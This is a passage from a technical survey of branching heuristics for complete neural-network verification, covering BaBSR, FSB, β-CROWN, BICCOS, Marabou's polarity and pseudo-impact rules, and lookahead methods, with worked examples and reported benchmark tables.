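The estimate starts from a lower bound that Wong and Kolter published in 2018. The bound is quick to compute and encloses each unstable ReLU between the same two parallel lines that Neurify uses. The method works backwards from the output and gives each neuron a number ν, the rate at which the relaxed f falls as the neuron's output rises. In the last hidden layer, ν is minus the neuron's weight in f. To go back one layer, the method multiplies each ν by the slope of that neuron's lines, u/(u − l), and then by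 the weights.

Let b be the constant that the neuron adds to its weighted sum, usually called its bias. An unstable neuron then contributes two constant terms to the lower bound on f:

- −νb·u/(u − l), which is the effect of the bias, scaled by the slope;
- ul/(u − l)·max(ν, 0), which is the cost of the upper line's height. It is never positive, and it is zero when ν is negative, because the bound then uses the lower line, which passes through the origin.

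Fixing the neuron removes the second term and changes the slope to 0 (inactive) or 1 (active), so the first term becomes 0 or −νb. The bias term therefore changes by νb·u/(u − l) in the inactive half and by νb·(u/(u − l) − 1) in the active half. BaBSR takes the smaller change and adds the saving from the second term:

s = | min( νb·u/(u − l), νb·(u/(u − l) − 1) ) − ul/(u − l)·max(ν, 0) |.

It splits the neuron with the largest s. A single backward pass gives every ν, and therefore every score.

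On the two-neuron network, ν is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Both neurons have zero bias and ul/(u − l) = −1, so their scores are 1 and 0.5. Each score is again the product of output weight and triangle error. BaBSR therefore splits A first, which leads to five problems instead of three.

The formula leaves out everything a split changes in earlier layers and any tightening of later neurons' bounds. Bunel and colleagues considered recomputing the whole estimate for each neuron, but this could take two backward passes per neuron. They observed that the two constant terms usually dominate when the weights within each layer have similar sizes. The shortcut fails on the network with neurons C, D and E that illustrated DeepSplit's indirect effect. C has ν = −1.6 and no bias, so its score is 0, while D and E score 0.4 each. BaBSR would split D or E first and need five problems, although splitting C first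 needs only three.

BaBSR has two more rules for cases where Bunel and colleagues found its score unreliable. It ignores a large convolutional layer with a small kernel, whose weight matrix is mostly zeros, until the scores in all other layers are small. If every score is close to zero, BaBSR must use another method, such as choosing at random with a preference for denser layers.

Bunel and colleagues report that BaBSR is much better at finding effective neurons than the rules in Reluplex and Neurify. To evaluate the ranking better, they added a smaller version of one of their digit networks. On the full network, with 4,804 ReLUs, each linear program took more than two seconds, so fewer than 1,800 could be solved within the one-hour limit. On the smaller version, with 1,226 ReLUs, each took 0.17 seconds.

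Bunel and colleagues also used estimated bounds to choose input splits. Their method BaBSB halves the input for which the worse half has the highest estimated bound. On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, it solved 98.4% within one hour, while Reluplex had solved 79.3% after two hours. Another version was identical except that it always halved the longest side of the region, and they attribute a significant part of BaBSB's lead to its better choice of input.

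### FSB: computing real bounds for a few candidates

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021) partly returned to strong branching in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*. Their filtered smart branching (FSB) chooses a neuron in three steps.

1. Score every unstable neuron in two ways, with a variant of the BaBSR formula and with its second term alone.
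2. In each hidden layer, keep the top neuron under each score, which gives at most two candidates per layer.
3. Compute a lower bound on f in both halves of each candidate's split, and choose the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound.

FSB computes the bounds in step 3 with two methods, Wong and Kolter's and CROWN, and keeps the better result. CROWN is a form of bound propagation that gives each unstable neuron a lower line of slope 0 or 1.

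On the two-neuron network, the worse half has a bound of −0.25 after a split on A and 0.25 after a split on B, so if both neurons are on the shortlist, step 3 selects B and the verifier finishes in three problems. The rule as De Palma and colleagues define it would shortlist only A, because A and B are in the same layer and the two scores agree when there are no biases. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes FSB more loosely, as testing a few of BaBSR's best candidates. If FSB tests two candidates from this layer, it selects B.

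The variant of the BaBSR formula in step 1 replaces a minimum with a maximum, or the reverse, depending on the sign convention. De Palma and colleagues intended this to favour splits that improve both halves, but as printed it seems to do the opposite. For a neuron with l = −2, u = 2, ν = 1 and b = 1, the estimated gain is 1.5 in the inactive half and 0.5 in the active half. BaBSR scores this neuron 0.5, and the variant scores it 1.5. If this reading is right, FSB's preference for balanced splits comes entirely from step 3.

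### Training a network to imitate strong branching

The slow scoring in strong branching can also be done in advance, to train a model that predicts good splits. Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a graph neural network, which takes a graph as its input, to imitate strong branching. The graph is the network under verification, with its neurons as nodes. If the model's choice turns out badly, the verifier falls back on BaBSR.

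Lu and Kumar report that, on several convolutional networks, their learned rule used roughly 50% fewer branches and 50% less time than the best hand-designed rule then available. A model trained on small networks also did about as well on large ones, so users need not collect examples of strong branching on large networks, where it takes the most computation. Wang and colleagues later collected results that vary more from network to network. With bounds from linear programs, the learned rule took 24%, 52% and 62% less time than BaBSR on three networks, and used 45%, 54% and 67% fewer branches.

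De Palma and colleagues compared the learned rule with FSB under the same bounding method. They retrained the model for that method but left out a step that keeps adjusting it during verification, because Lu and Kumar had found this step helped only modestly. The test used the three convolutional CIFAR10 classifiers from Lu and Kumar's benchmark, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit. Each cell gives the average time in seconds, the average number of sub-problems, and the share of timeouts.

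| Rule | Base (3,172 ReLUs) | Wide (6,244 ReLUs) | Deep (6,756 ReLUs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 823 / 146,700 / 20% | 524 / 67,496 / 11% | 234 / 15,443 / 4% |
| FSB's variant score alone | 704 / 125,989 / 17% | 300 / 38,477 / 6% | 256 / 13,573 / 4% |
| Graph network | 634 / 92,904 / 14% | 275 / 25,337 / 6% | 88 / 3,959 / 1% |
| FSB | 546 / 85,434 / 12% | 247 / 20,324 / 6% | 32 / 1,702 / 0% |

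FSB was the fastest on all three networks and needed no training. Compared with BaBSR, it saved about a third of the time on Base and half on Wide, and was seven times faster on Deep. On Deep, the whole gain came from testing candidates. Used alone there, the variant score needed 12% fewer sub-problems than BaBSR but took 9% longer, because it tends to split neurons in early layers, and each such split forces the verifier to recompute the bounds of more later neurons.

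The benchmark probably exaggerates the lead over BaBSR. Lu and Kumar chose the size of each pixel change to give the property a certain difficulty for BaBSR, which excludes properties that BaBSR happens to solve quickly. They didn't filter the properties this way for the other rules. The comparison between FSB and the graph network doesn't have this problem, and it shows only a small lead for FSB except on Deep.

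### β-CROWN: including the split constraints in the bound

FSB needs many bounds, and bound propagation is the fastest way to compute them, but until 2021 it could not make full use of a split. A split limits the neuron's pre-activation to one side of zero, and a linear program includes this limit as a constraint. Ordinary bound propagation omits it and minimises over the whole input region, including inputs on the other side of the split.

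For example, suppose x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, the verifier has fixed neuron B as inactive, and propagation gives f ≥ 1.5 − 2·x1 + x2. This bound is smallest at (1, −1), where it equals −1.5. But B is inactive only where x1 − x2 ≤ 0, and at (1, −1) x1 − x2 is 2.

β-CROWN, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, adds a multiple of the constraint to the expression. For any β ≥ 0, the product β(x1 − x2) is zero or negative wherever B is inactive, so adding it can only lower the expression there, and the result is still a valid lower bound for this half. With β = 1, the bound becomes

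1.5 − 2·x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2) = 1.5 − x1,

which is at least 0.5 on the whole square. This is also the true minimum of the original expression under the constraint. If B were fixed as active, β-CROWN would subtract β(x1 − x2) instead.

For a neuron in a deeper layer, β-CROWN adds the multiple when the backward pass reaches that neuron, and relaxes the earlier neurons as usual. The final bound has the form

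f ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x of (a + Pβ)·x + q·β + c,

where a and c come from ordinary propagation, P and q carry the split constraints, and β now contains one number for each split neuron. The inner minimum has a simple formula, and a few steps of gradient ascent improve β. They don't have to find the best value, because every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound.

β-CROWN adjusts the slopes α of the neurons' lower lines in the same way, which explains the name α,β-CROWN. Wang and colleagues proved that with the best α and β, and the pre-activation bounds held fixed, the result equals the one from a linear program with the triangle relaxation and all split constraints. If the verifier also uses α and β to tighten the pre-activation bounds, the result can be better than that of the linear program.

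The split constraints also matter for completeness. *Fast and Complete* (2020), an earlier verifier based on CROWN, points out that branch and bound can consider every sub-problem and still fail to settle a property. Some combinations of phases are impossible, and without the split constraints a verifier may compute a negative bound for one of them even when no neuron is left to split. *Fast and Complete* needed a linear program to detect these cases.

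β-CROWN can detect them itself. Suppose one neuron with pre-activation x1 − x2 is inactive and another with pre-activation x1 − x2 − 1 is active, which no input allows. Adding β times the first pre-activation and subtracting β times the second raises the bound by exactly β. Since β can be as large as one likes, the bound has no limit, and the verifier can close the sub-problem.

### What a heuristic may cost on a GPU

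β-CROWN uses the same kinds of calculations as running or training a network, so a graphics processor (GPU) can handle many sub-problems at once. Linear programming solvers are hard to run this way. De Palma and colleagues also handled many sub-problems at once with BaDNB, their verifier built around FSB. BaDNB computes bounds by a different method, Lagrangian decomposition. It took between 100 and 1,600 sub-problems at a time, split each one, and bounded all the halves together.

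Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN with other verifiers on the same three networks. The cells again give average seconds, average number of branches, and timeouts:

| Bounds and ranking | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 / 1,021 / 36% | 2,871 / 813 / 49% | 2,751 / 401 / 39% |
| BaDNB, FSB | 309 / 38,239 / 7% | 166 / 11,214 / 4% | 10.5 / 368 / 0% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 / 509,609 / 6% | 118 / 217,691 / 3% | 6.1 / 205 / 0% |
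| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 / 208,018 / 3% | 78 / 116,913 / 2% | 5.7 / 41 / 0% |

With the BaBSR ranking held fixed, replacing linear programs with β-CROWN made verification about 10 times faster on Base and 450 times faster on Deep. Replacing BaBSR with FSB inside β-CROWN made it 1.9 times faster on Base, 1.5 times faster on Wide, and only slightly faster on Deep, where there are so few branches that fixed overhead probably takes most of the time. Wang and colleagues took the results for the other verifiers from earlier publications, so the timings come from different machines. Even so, the bounding method clearly affected speed more than the ranking did on these networks.

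The same collection includes MIPplanet, which gives the exact MILP encoding to a general solver and, according to Wang and colleagues, splits neurons at random. BaBSR with linear programs did clearly better only on Base, where it timed out on 36% of the properties and MIPplanet on 68%. On the other two networks, BaBSR timed out on 49% and 39%, and MIPplanet on 46% and 40%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking, because a general solver has other ways to tighten its bounds and the benchmark's selection of properties puts BaBSR at a disadvantage.

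The faster the bounding, the less time a heuristic can usefully spend on each choice. On Base, BaBSR with linear programs completed one branch every 2.3 seconds, so a rule that spent an extra tenth of a second on each choice would hardly have slowed it down. β-CROWN, using the same ranking, completed about 2,250 branches per second. It could complete about 225 branches in the time a rule spent a tenth of a second on one choice outside the batch, so a rule that slow would have to make the tree far smaller to save time overall.

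A rule that runs on the GPU together with the bounds is much faster. FSB tests at most two neurons per layer, so for a network with four hidden layers it bounds at most 16 half-problems per choice, using fast propagation. When De Palma and colleagues compared rules, they bounded each sub-problem with 100 iterations of a slower method, and found that every rule, including FSB and the graph network, took negligible time by comparison. Marabou and other verifiers look further ahead and use more computation for each choice.

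Making the verifier faster can also change which neurons are worth splitting. BaDNB computes the pre-activation bounds only once, at the start, so that it can get through more sub-problems. De Palma and colleagues found that this was worth the looser bounds. But keeping the old bounds removes the indirect effect that DeepSplit measures. In the network with C, D and E, splitting C makes D and E stable only if the verifier recomputes their bounds. Otherwise, splitting C first leaves the bound on f at −0.3 in both halves.

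Branching still matters to current verifiers. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) argues that how well branch and bound scales depends on the branching heuristic. The results on these three networks support the weaker claim that a better ranking roughly halved the time on the harder properties once the bounds were fast to compute.

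### MN-BaB: joint constraints and the price of a split

The triangle relaxation treats each neuron separately, even in the linear program that β-CROWN matches. A multi-neuron constraint restricts several neurons together. In the two-neuron network, the outputs yA and yB of neurons A and B satisfy yA + 0.5·yB ≤ 2 for every input, but the separate triangles allow this sum to be 2.5 at (1, 1). Since f = 2.25 − yA − 0.5·yB, the constraint gives f ≥ 0.25 and proves the property without a split.

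Such constraints cannot replace splitting on larger networks. Wang and colleagues compared β-CROWN, using FSB, with PRIMA, a verifier that relies on multi-neuron constraints and does not split. They tested both on nine networks, with 1,000 images for each. β-CROWN proved more images robust than PRIMA on eight networks and the same number on the ninth. On a small convolutional digit network, β-CROWN proved 72.7% of the images robust in an average of 7 seconds per image, while PRIMA proved 59.8% in an average of 42 seconds.

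MN-BaB, the verifier in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), uses both techniques. BaBSR and FSB estimate the gain from a split without the joint constraints, so they may rank a neuron highly even though a joint constraint has already removed most of its error.

MN-BaB therefore computes its scores from the joint constraints. Each constraint has a multiplier γ, which plays the same role as β for a split. If γ is positive, the constraint is active, meaning that the relaxed minimum lies on its boundary. Multiplying γ by a neuron's coefficients in the constraints shows how sensitive the bound is to that neuron's input and output. The resulting rule is called Active Constraint Score Branching.

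A split in an early layer can change the bounds of every later layer, so it may take much longer to process than a split near the output. FSB's variant score had this problem on the Deep network, where it reduced the number of sub-problems but took longer overall. Cost Adjusted Branching therefore divides each split's estimated gain by its expected processing time and picks the neuron with the best ratio. The method works with any estimate of that time. If one split should raise the bound by 0.4 but requires new bounds in five layers, and another should raise it by 0.3 but requires them in only one, the second is the better choice.

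### GenBaB: splitting activations that are not ReLUs

Splitting a ReLU at zero leaves two straight pieces, but a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid, has no point where a split would leave straight pieces. A split still helps, because a curve is closer to a straight line over a shorter range, but some relaxation error always remains. Wang and colleagues note that this makes it hard to guarantee that the search will finish. Shmuel and Katz wrote in 2026 that case splitting had nevertheless been applied successfully to general activation functions.

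*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) introduced GenBaB, which extends branch and bound to general nonlinear functions. The verifier must then choose where to split a neuron as well as which neuron to split, and zero is often a poor place. For example, on the range from −1 to 3, the straight line between the end points of x² is up to 4 above the curve. Splitting at zero leaves errors of up to 0.25 on the left and 2.25 on the right, while splitting at 1 leaves at most 1 on each side.

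The older scores also don't work for functions other than ReLU, because BaBSR's formula assumes that a fixed neuron has slope 0 or 1. GenBaB instead uses Bound Propagation with Shortcuts (BBPS) to estimate the bound that each piece would have after the split. Computing this bound in full would mean passing the changed lines back through all the earlier layers for every candidate. To avoid this, BBPS saves linear bounds on each neuron's pre-activation, in terms of the inputs, during the first attempt at a proof. When it considers a split, it changes the lines at that neuron and substitutes the saved bounds, which gives a bound in terms of the inputs in one step.

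This estimate includes effects on the input terms that BaBSR leaves out. On the two-neuron network, the pre-activations are exact linear expressions in the inputs, so BBPS would give the same bounds as FSB: −0.25 and 1.25 for A, and 0.25 and 0.25 for B. In deeper layers, the saved bounds are approximate and don't account for later splits.

### BICCOS: reusing closed sub-problems

All of these methods use a closed sub-problem only to shorten the list of open ones. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, turn a closed sub-problem into a constraint that may help to close others. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN.

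Let z be 1 when a neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. Suppose the verifier proves the property in the sub-problem where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive. There is then no counterexample with z1 = z3 = 0, so any counterexample must satisfy

z1 + z3 ≥ 1.

In general, if a closed sub-problem has a set P of active neurons and a set N of inactive ones, the constraint is

(sum of z over P) − (sum of z over N) ≤ |P| − 1,

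where |P| is the number of neurons in P. Only the exact combination that the verifier has just closed breaks this constraint. When the verifier relaxes the problem, z can be any number between 0 and 1, and the constraint can then tighten the bounds even before the search has split the neurons in it. Optimisation researchers call such an added constraint a cutting plane, or cut.

In this form, a cut does not help the rest of the tree that produced it. Every other open sub-problem separated from the closed one at some split, so at least one neuron in the cut has the opposite phase there. If neuron 1 is active, for example, then z1 = 1, and z1 + z3 ≥ 1 holds for any z3. The cut can help only in a tree that splits different neurons, or after the verifier has shortened the cut.

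BICCOS does both. It shortens a cut by dropping neurons that the proof didn't need, which it chooses using influence scores for the neurons on each path. On the two-neuron network, suppose that the verifier splits A first and later verifies the sub-problem in which A and B are both active. The cut is zA + zB ≤ 1. But the proof also works with only B fixed as active, so the verifier can drop A from the cut, which leaves zB ≤ 0. It then has to search for counterexamples only where B is inactive, throughout the tree.

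Before the main search, BICCOS also grows many shallow trees that begin with different splits. Zhou and colleagues call this multi-tree search. Each sub-problem that closes in one of these trees yields a cut that may help the main search.

An earlier extension of α,β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, could already include arbitrary linear constraints (cuts) in bound propagation, but it took them from a MILP solver. On a large network, the solver may not produce any before time runs out. GCP-CROWN also could not handle a cut containing the z of a neuron that the search had already fixed. Zhou and colleagues changed the propagation formula to allow this, so that all sub-problems can share the same list of cuts without editing.

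In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, BICCOS generated hundreds of useful cuts during a search. They report that it consistently solved more instances than the other leading verifiers over a wide range of benchmarks, including CIFAR100 and Tiny ImageNet image classifiers that were too large for a MILP solver to generate cuts for.

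## Marabou: balanced splits, measured impact and learned choices

Marabou runs on CPUs and solves linear programs during its search, so it can spend more time choosing each split than a verifier that runs on a GPU. Since 2020, its developers have ranked neurons by comparing how evenly their bounds lie around zero, measuring their effect on the relaxation's errors, using a trained model, and simulating the next splits.

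### Split-and-Conquer: sharing the work among processors

Wu and colleagues introduced Split-and-Conquer in 2020 so that Marabou could use many processors at once. It works as follows.

1. Divide the problem into as many sub-problems as there are processors, and give each a time limit.
2. Run the solver on each sub-problem. If any run finds a counterexample, stop.
3. If a run reaches its limit, divide that sub-problem into four and put the pieces in the queue, with a limit 1.5 times as long.
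4. When the queue is empty, report that the property holds.

The work done in a run that times out is wasted. Each such run adds four new runs to the queue, so when the property is true, fewer than a quarter of all runs time out. These runs can still take up more than a quarter of the total time, since each uses its whole time limit while other runs may finish quickly.

With several processors, the two halves of a split should also be about equally hard. Wu and colleagues give the example of one split whose halves take 10 and 300 seconds, and another whose halves take 150 and 160. Both splits take 310 seconds on one processor, but on two processors the first takes 300 seconds and the second takes 160.

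### Polarity: looking for an even split

To find balanced splits cheaply, Wu and colleagues defined the polarity of an unstable neuron as

p = (u + l)/(u − l).

A neuron's polarity lies between −1 and 1, and is 0 when its bounds are symmetric around zero. A neuron that ranges from −1 to 9 has polarity 0.8. Fixing it as inactive leaves a range of width 1, while fixing it as active leaves a range of width 9, so the inactive half is probably much easier. Marabou considers only the first 5% of the unstable neurons, counting from the input, because more neurons depend on the early ones. It splits the one whose polarity is closest to zero.

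In the two-neuron example, A and B both range from −2 to 2, so both have polarity 0, and the verifier needs three or five problems depending on how it breaks the tie. The rule ignores the output, since its formula includes neither the weights in f nor the point where the proof failed. It does better on the network with neurons C, D and E from the discussion of DeepSplit. C has polarity 0, while D and E range from −1 to 4 and have polarity 0.6, so the verifier correctly splits C first. For a neuron with polarity p whose range has width w, the greatest error of the triangle relaxation is w(1 − p²)/4, so among equally wide neurons the most balanced one has the largest error.

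Marabou also uses polarity to decide which phase to try first. If the polarity is positive, Marabou starts with the active phase because it covers the wider range and is more likely to contain a counterexample.

Very unbalanced neurons make poor splits, but a preprocessing step called iterative propagation sometimes removes them. It temporarily fixes each unstable neuron in its narrower phase and runs the solver for two seconds. If the solver proves that this phase contains no counterexample, Marabou fixes the neuron in the other phase for the rest of the search.

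Wu and colleagues tested these methods on 680 problems with a one-hour limit. The TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. The table shows the number of problems solved. Every version except the first used eight processors.

| Version | ACAS Xu (180) | TinyTaxiNet (200) | Digits (300) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou on one processor | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
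| Input splits | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Neuron splits by polarity | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Best combination | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

With input splits, eight processors solved fewer image problems than one processor did without dividing them. The best combination splits inputs on ACAS Xu and neurons elsewhere, and adds the choice of phase and the preprocessing. Like the Neurify experiments, this test doesn't compare the neuron ranking with any other.

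### The sum of infeasibilities and pseudo-impact

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, ranked neurons by measurements taken during the search. Because Marabou searches for a counterexample, it adds the condition f ≤ 0 to the relaxation. The linear program may then return a point where some neurons have impossible outputs. For a neuron with pre-activation x and output y, the error at that point is

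min(y − x, y).

The first expression is the error if the neuron is active, and the second is the error if it is inactive. Neither can be negative within the triangle. The sum of these errors over all ReLUs is called the sum of infeasibilities. If the sum is zero, every neuron's output is correct and the point is a real counterexample.

On the two-neuron network, the smallest possible sum is 0.5, at the corner (1, 1). A has no error there, but B has a pre-activation of 0 and its output must be 0.5 to bring f down to zero.

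The sum is hard to minimise directly because each error is the smaller of two expressions. DeepSoI therefore assumes a phase for each neuron, which leaves one linear expression per neuron, and minimises the total with a linear program. The assumed phases change only what the program minimises, so every neuron keeps its triangle. DeepSoI then switches the assumed phase of a randomly chosen neuron and solves again. It accepts the switch if the total doesn't rise. If the total rises by d, it still accepts the switch with probability exp(−10d), which is 37% for a rise of 0.1, so the search can leave a poor combination of phases. It stops after two rejections, and Marabou then splits a neuron.

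Each switch also shows how much that neuron's phase matters. Marabou records the size of the change in the total, Δ, and updates the neuron's pseudo-impact:

new score = 0.5 × old score + 0.5 × Δ.

At the next split, Marabou chooses the neuron with the highest score. Ranking the neurons requires no extra linear programs, because it uses the ones DeepSoI has already solved while looking for a counterexample. All scores start at zero and are unreliable at first, so Marabou uses a fixed rule such as polarity for roughly the first three levels of the tree.

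The two-neuron network is small enough to calculate the minimum total for every combination of assumed phases:

| | B active | B inactive |
|---|---|---|
| A active | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A inactive | 2 | 2.5 |

All four totals are positive, which proves that there is no counterexample, but checking every combination is possible only in tiny networks. Switching A changes the total by 1.5 or 2, and switching B changes it by 0 or 0.5, so pseudo-impact would rank A first, which is again the wrong choice. Pseudo-impact measures the difference between a neuron's two phases, and this difference can be zero even when a split would let the verifier close both halves, as happens with B.

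The measurements helped a little on larger networks. Wu and colleagues tested several versions on 990 problems from 11 networks, each on one processor with a one-hour limit. With the older Split-and-Conquer ranking, Marabou solved 463 problems without DeepSoI's search and 711 with it. Replacing that ranking with pseudo-impact raised the number to 730, an increase of less than 3%. The new ranking solved 11 more problems on the taxiing networks but five fewer on a digit network with four hidden layers. Running both versions in parallel solved 742, so neither ranking was best on every problem.

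Marabou 2.0 (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) uses DeepSoI by default instead of the earlier Reluplex procedure. It keeps Split-and-Conquer, and by default divides the inputs only if there are ten or fewer. It also offers a mode in which every processor works on the whole problem with a different random seed, since one of DeepSoI's random searches may succeed sooner than the others.

### Learning to split from earlier queries

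People often check many properties of the same network, but a fixed splitting rule does not improve from one query to the next. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, used reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses Marabou's splits. The agent is a neural network that estimates the long-term reward of each possible split and picks the split with the highest estimate.

For each neuron, the agent receives its bounds, its phase if known, its contribution to the sum of infeasibilities, its polarity and its BaBSR score. It also receives the depth in the tree, the number of splits so far and the number of neurons still to fix. An action is a choice of neuron and of the phase to try first. Once Marabou has finished the part of the tree below that split, the agent receives the reward

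−(number of splits made there)/(2ᵏ − 1),

where k is the number of neurons that were still unfixed. The denominator is the number of splits in a full tree, so an early proof costs little and an exhaustive search costs 1. Swisa and Katz first tried a penalty of 1 for every split, but it gave too little guidance.

The chosen reward barely distinguishes small sub-trees from much larger ones when many neurons are unfixed. With 40 unfixed neurons, the full tree has about 10¹² splits. A sub-tree of ten splits then has a penalty of about 10⁻¹¹, and one of 10,000 splits has a penalty of about 10⁻⁸, so both penalties are practically zero.

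This may be one reason why the agent needed demonstrations. Training from scratch took too much computation and gave no overall gain. Swisa and Katz therefore recorded searches that used existing heuristics and trained the agent to imitate the heuristics' choices while also predicting the rewards. They then let the agent explore and gradually reduced the weight on imitation. Training took 45,000 splits and about two hours in total.

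The experiments cover only ACAS Xu. One agent handled the four standard safety properties on all 45 networks. Another handled 3,000 robustness queries on a single network, each testing whether the network's advice stays the same near a given input. Each agent trained on about 5% of its queries, and the table covers the rest. All methods used pseudo-impact for the first three levels. They had a one-hour limit, and unsolved queries are counted as taking the full hour.

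| Rule | Safety: solved of 170 | Safety: average seconds | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Robustness: average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 147 | 693 | 2,848 | 328 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 | 2,826 | 349 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 | 2,794 | 377 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 | 2,407 | 750 |

Swisa and Katz report average time reductions between 5.88% and 56.20%. Both figures come from the robustness queries, where the smallest reduction was relative to polarity and the largest was relative to pseudo-impact, which did far worse here than on the 2022 image networks. Compared with the best fixed rule, the agent saved about 6% of the time on robustness and 10% on safety. On the safety properties, it was faster despite using about 5% more iterations of the solver's main loop than polarity and 8% more than BaBSR.

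The evidence that the agent transfers to other networks is limited. It was trained on about ten safety queries, which could have covered at most about ten of the 45 networks, and it still did well on the whole set. But all 45 networks have the same architecture and task. Swisa and Katz leave transfer to other input sizes and architectures to future work, although Lu and Kumar's graph network had already transferred between small and large networks.

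### Lookahead: simulating two levels of splits

FSB, the rule in α,β-CROWN, tests each candidate by computing bounds for both halves of its split. In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a second level of splits to the test. Their verifier shortlists candidates with a score that is quick to compute, then simulates a split on each one. In each half, it uses an ordinary heuristic to choose a second neuron and simulates that split too. It scores the four resulting sub-problems, restores its original state and makes the split with the best combined score.

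This lookahead takes six bound propagations per candidate, two at the first level and four at the second. Marabou tests ten candidates, so each choice takes 60 propagations. α,β-CROWN tests 15, which takes 90 per choice. Davis and colleagues therefore use lookahead only for the first five levels of the tree in Marabou and the first five rounds in α,β-CROWN, and then return to the usual rule.

Marabou's score counts the neurons that become stable. If a split fixes a other neurons in one half and b in the other, its score is

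ab/(a + b + 1).

Fixing five neurons in each half gives a score of 2.3, while fixing nine in one half and one in the other gives 0.8. For a two-level score, Marabou applies the formula again to the scores of the halves. In the network with C, D and E, splitting C fixes D and E in both halves, for a one-level score of 0.8. Splitting D fixes nothing else in its active half, so it scores 0. Like polarity, this count does not account for the output. The version for α,β-CROWN uses the neurons' bounds and can include an estimate of their influence on the output.

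Davis and colleagues added lookahead to two of Marabou's existing rules, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. In the NAP benchmark, patterns of neuron phases define the properties, and the NN4Sys networks come from computer systems. The table gives the number of problems solved:

| Benchmark | BaBSR | BaBSR with lookahead | Pseudo-impact | Pseudo-impact with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP (235) | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
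| NN4Sys (120) | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Four digit networks (2,000) | 1,082 | 1,101 | 1,073 | 1,083 |

The paper's headline figure of up to 57% more solved problems comes from NAP, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47. Over all 2,355 problems, lookahead solved 3% more with BaBSR and 2% more with pseudo-impact. Davis and colleagues solved 47 NAP problems with their standard setting of 5, apparently the number of levels that use lookahead, but only 36 with 4 or 6. Such a large difference between neighbouring settings suggests that part of the gain was luck, although every setting beat BaBSR alone.

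The α,β-CROWN experiments compared lookahead with FSB on large image classifiers. Among the true properties that needed branch and bound, lookahead solved 413 and FSB 411. Lookahead was also 15% to 24% faster on average, depending on the network. Using it for one round gave nearly the same times as using it for five or ten, so most of the benefit seems to come from the first choice.

### Lookahead lemmas: keeping what the simulations prove

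A simulated split can also prove facts that remain useful whichever neuron the verifier splits. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, run simulations only to collect such facts, or lemmas. Before the search starts, they fix unstable neurons one at a time in each phase and compute quick bounds. This can produce two kinds of lemma. If a phase is impossible, the neuron must have the other phase. If fixing one neuron makes another stable, the first neuron's phase implies the second's.

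In the network with C, D and E, fixing C as active makes D and E active, and so does fixing C as inactive. C must be in one of these two phases, so D and E are always active. The verifier can then replace D and E with their exact expressions, which proves the property without any split.

Davis and Wu store the lemmas as logical clauses and use them in several ways during the search:

- If the phases fixed in a sub-problem contradict the lemmas, the verifier closes it without computing bounds.
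- If a neuron's bounds are tighter in both simulated halves, the looser of the two results holds for the whole problem.
- If one phase in a cut follows from the others, the verifier drops it, and the shorter cut applies to more sub-problems.
- When the search has permanently fixed more neurons, the verifier repeats the simulations, because the tighter bounds may prove new lemmas.

In the earlier lookahead paper, Davis and colleagues left this kind of phase fixing out of α,β-CROWN because they considered it unsound there, since α-CROWN's bounds can become looser when a neuron is fixed. Davis and Wu use bounds from both halves in α,β-CROWN as well. Their proof requires only that the bounds in each half are valid, so looser bounds may prove fewer lemmas but not false ones.

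The baseline in Marabou already learned cuts from closed sub-problems, using a method called PICID. With a 20-minute limit, the lemmas raised the number of proved properties from 99 to 124 on ACAS Xu, from 102 to 137 on digit networks, and from 242 to 266 on SafeNLP, a set of language-processing networks. On SafeNLP, however, Marabou found fewer counterexamples with the lemmas (575) than without them (596). Davis and Wu attribute this to chance, because the lemmas change the search order and may delay the sub-problem that contains a counterexample.

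The gain was smaller in α,β-CROWN, which already uses BICCOS cuts. The number of properties proved over four image benchmarks rose from 405 to 414. The simulations took between 0.2% and 6% of the running time in α,β-CROWN. In Marabou, they took less than 0.1% on SafeNLP, 2.6% on ACAS Xu and 19% on the digit networks. Checking phases against the lemmas closed about 1% of the sub-problems it was applied to in Marabou, whereas more than 90% of the attempts to shorten a cut succeeded. These rates do not show how much time each technique saved.

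### When a better choice repays its cost

Suppose a verifier spends time b on each sub-problem, and a better splitting rule adds time c to each. Using that rule throughout saves time only if the search tree shrinks to less than b/(b + c) of its former size. If c equals b, the tree must shrink by more than half. A normal split needs two bound propagations, one for each half, and Marabou's lookahead adds 60. If Marabou used lookahead at every split and propagation took all the running time, lookahead would save time only if the tree shrank to less than 1/31 of its former size.

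Lookahead is easier to justify at the top of the tree, where a wasted split doubles all the work underneath. The top five levels contain at most 31 splits, so the time spent on lookahead is limited, while the possible saving grows with the difficulty of the problem. In one extreme example from Davis and colleagues, an easy NAP problem, lookahead took 2.2 seconds and raised the total time from 0.2 to 2.5 seconds. In the other, a hard NN4Sys problem, it took 7 seconds and cut the total from 538 to 66 seconds.

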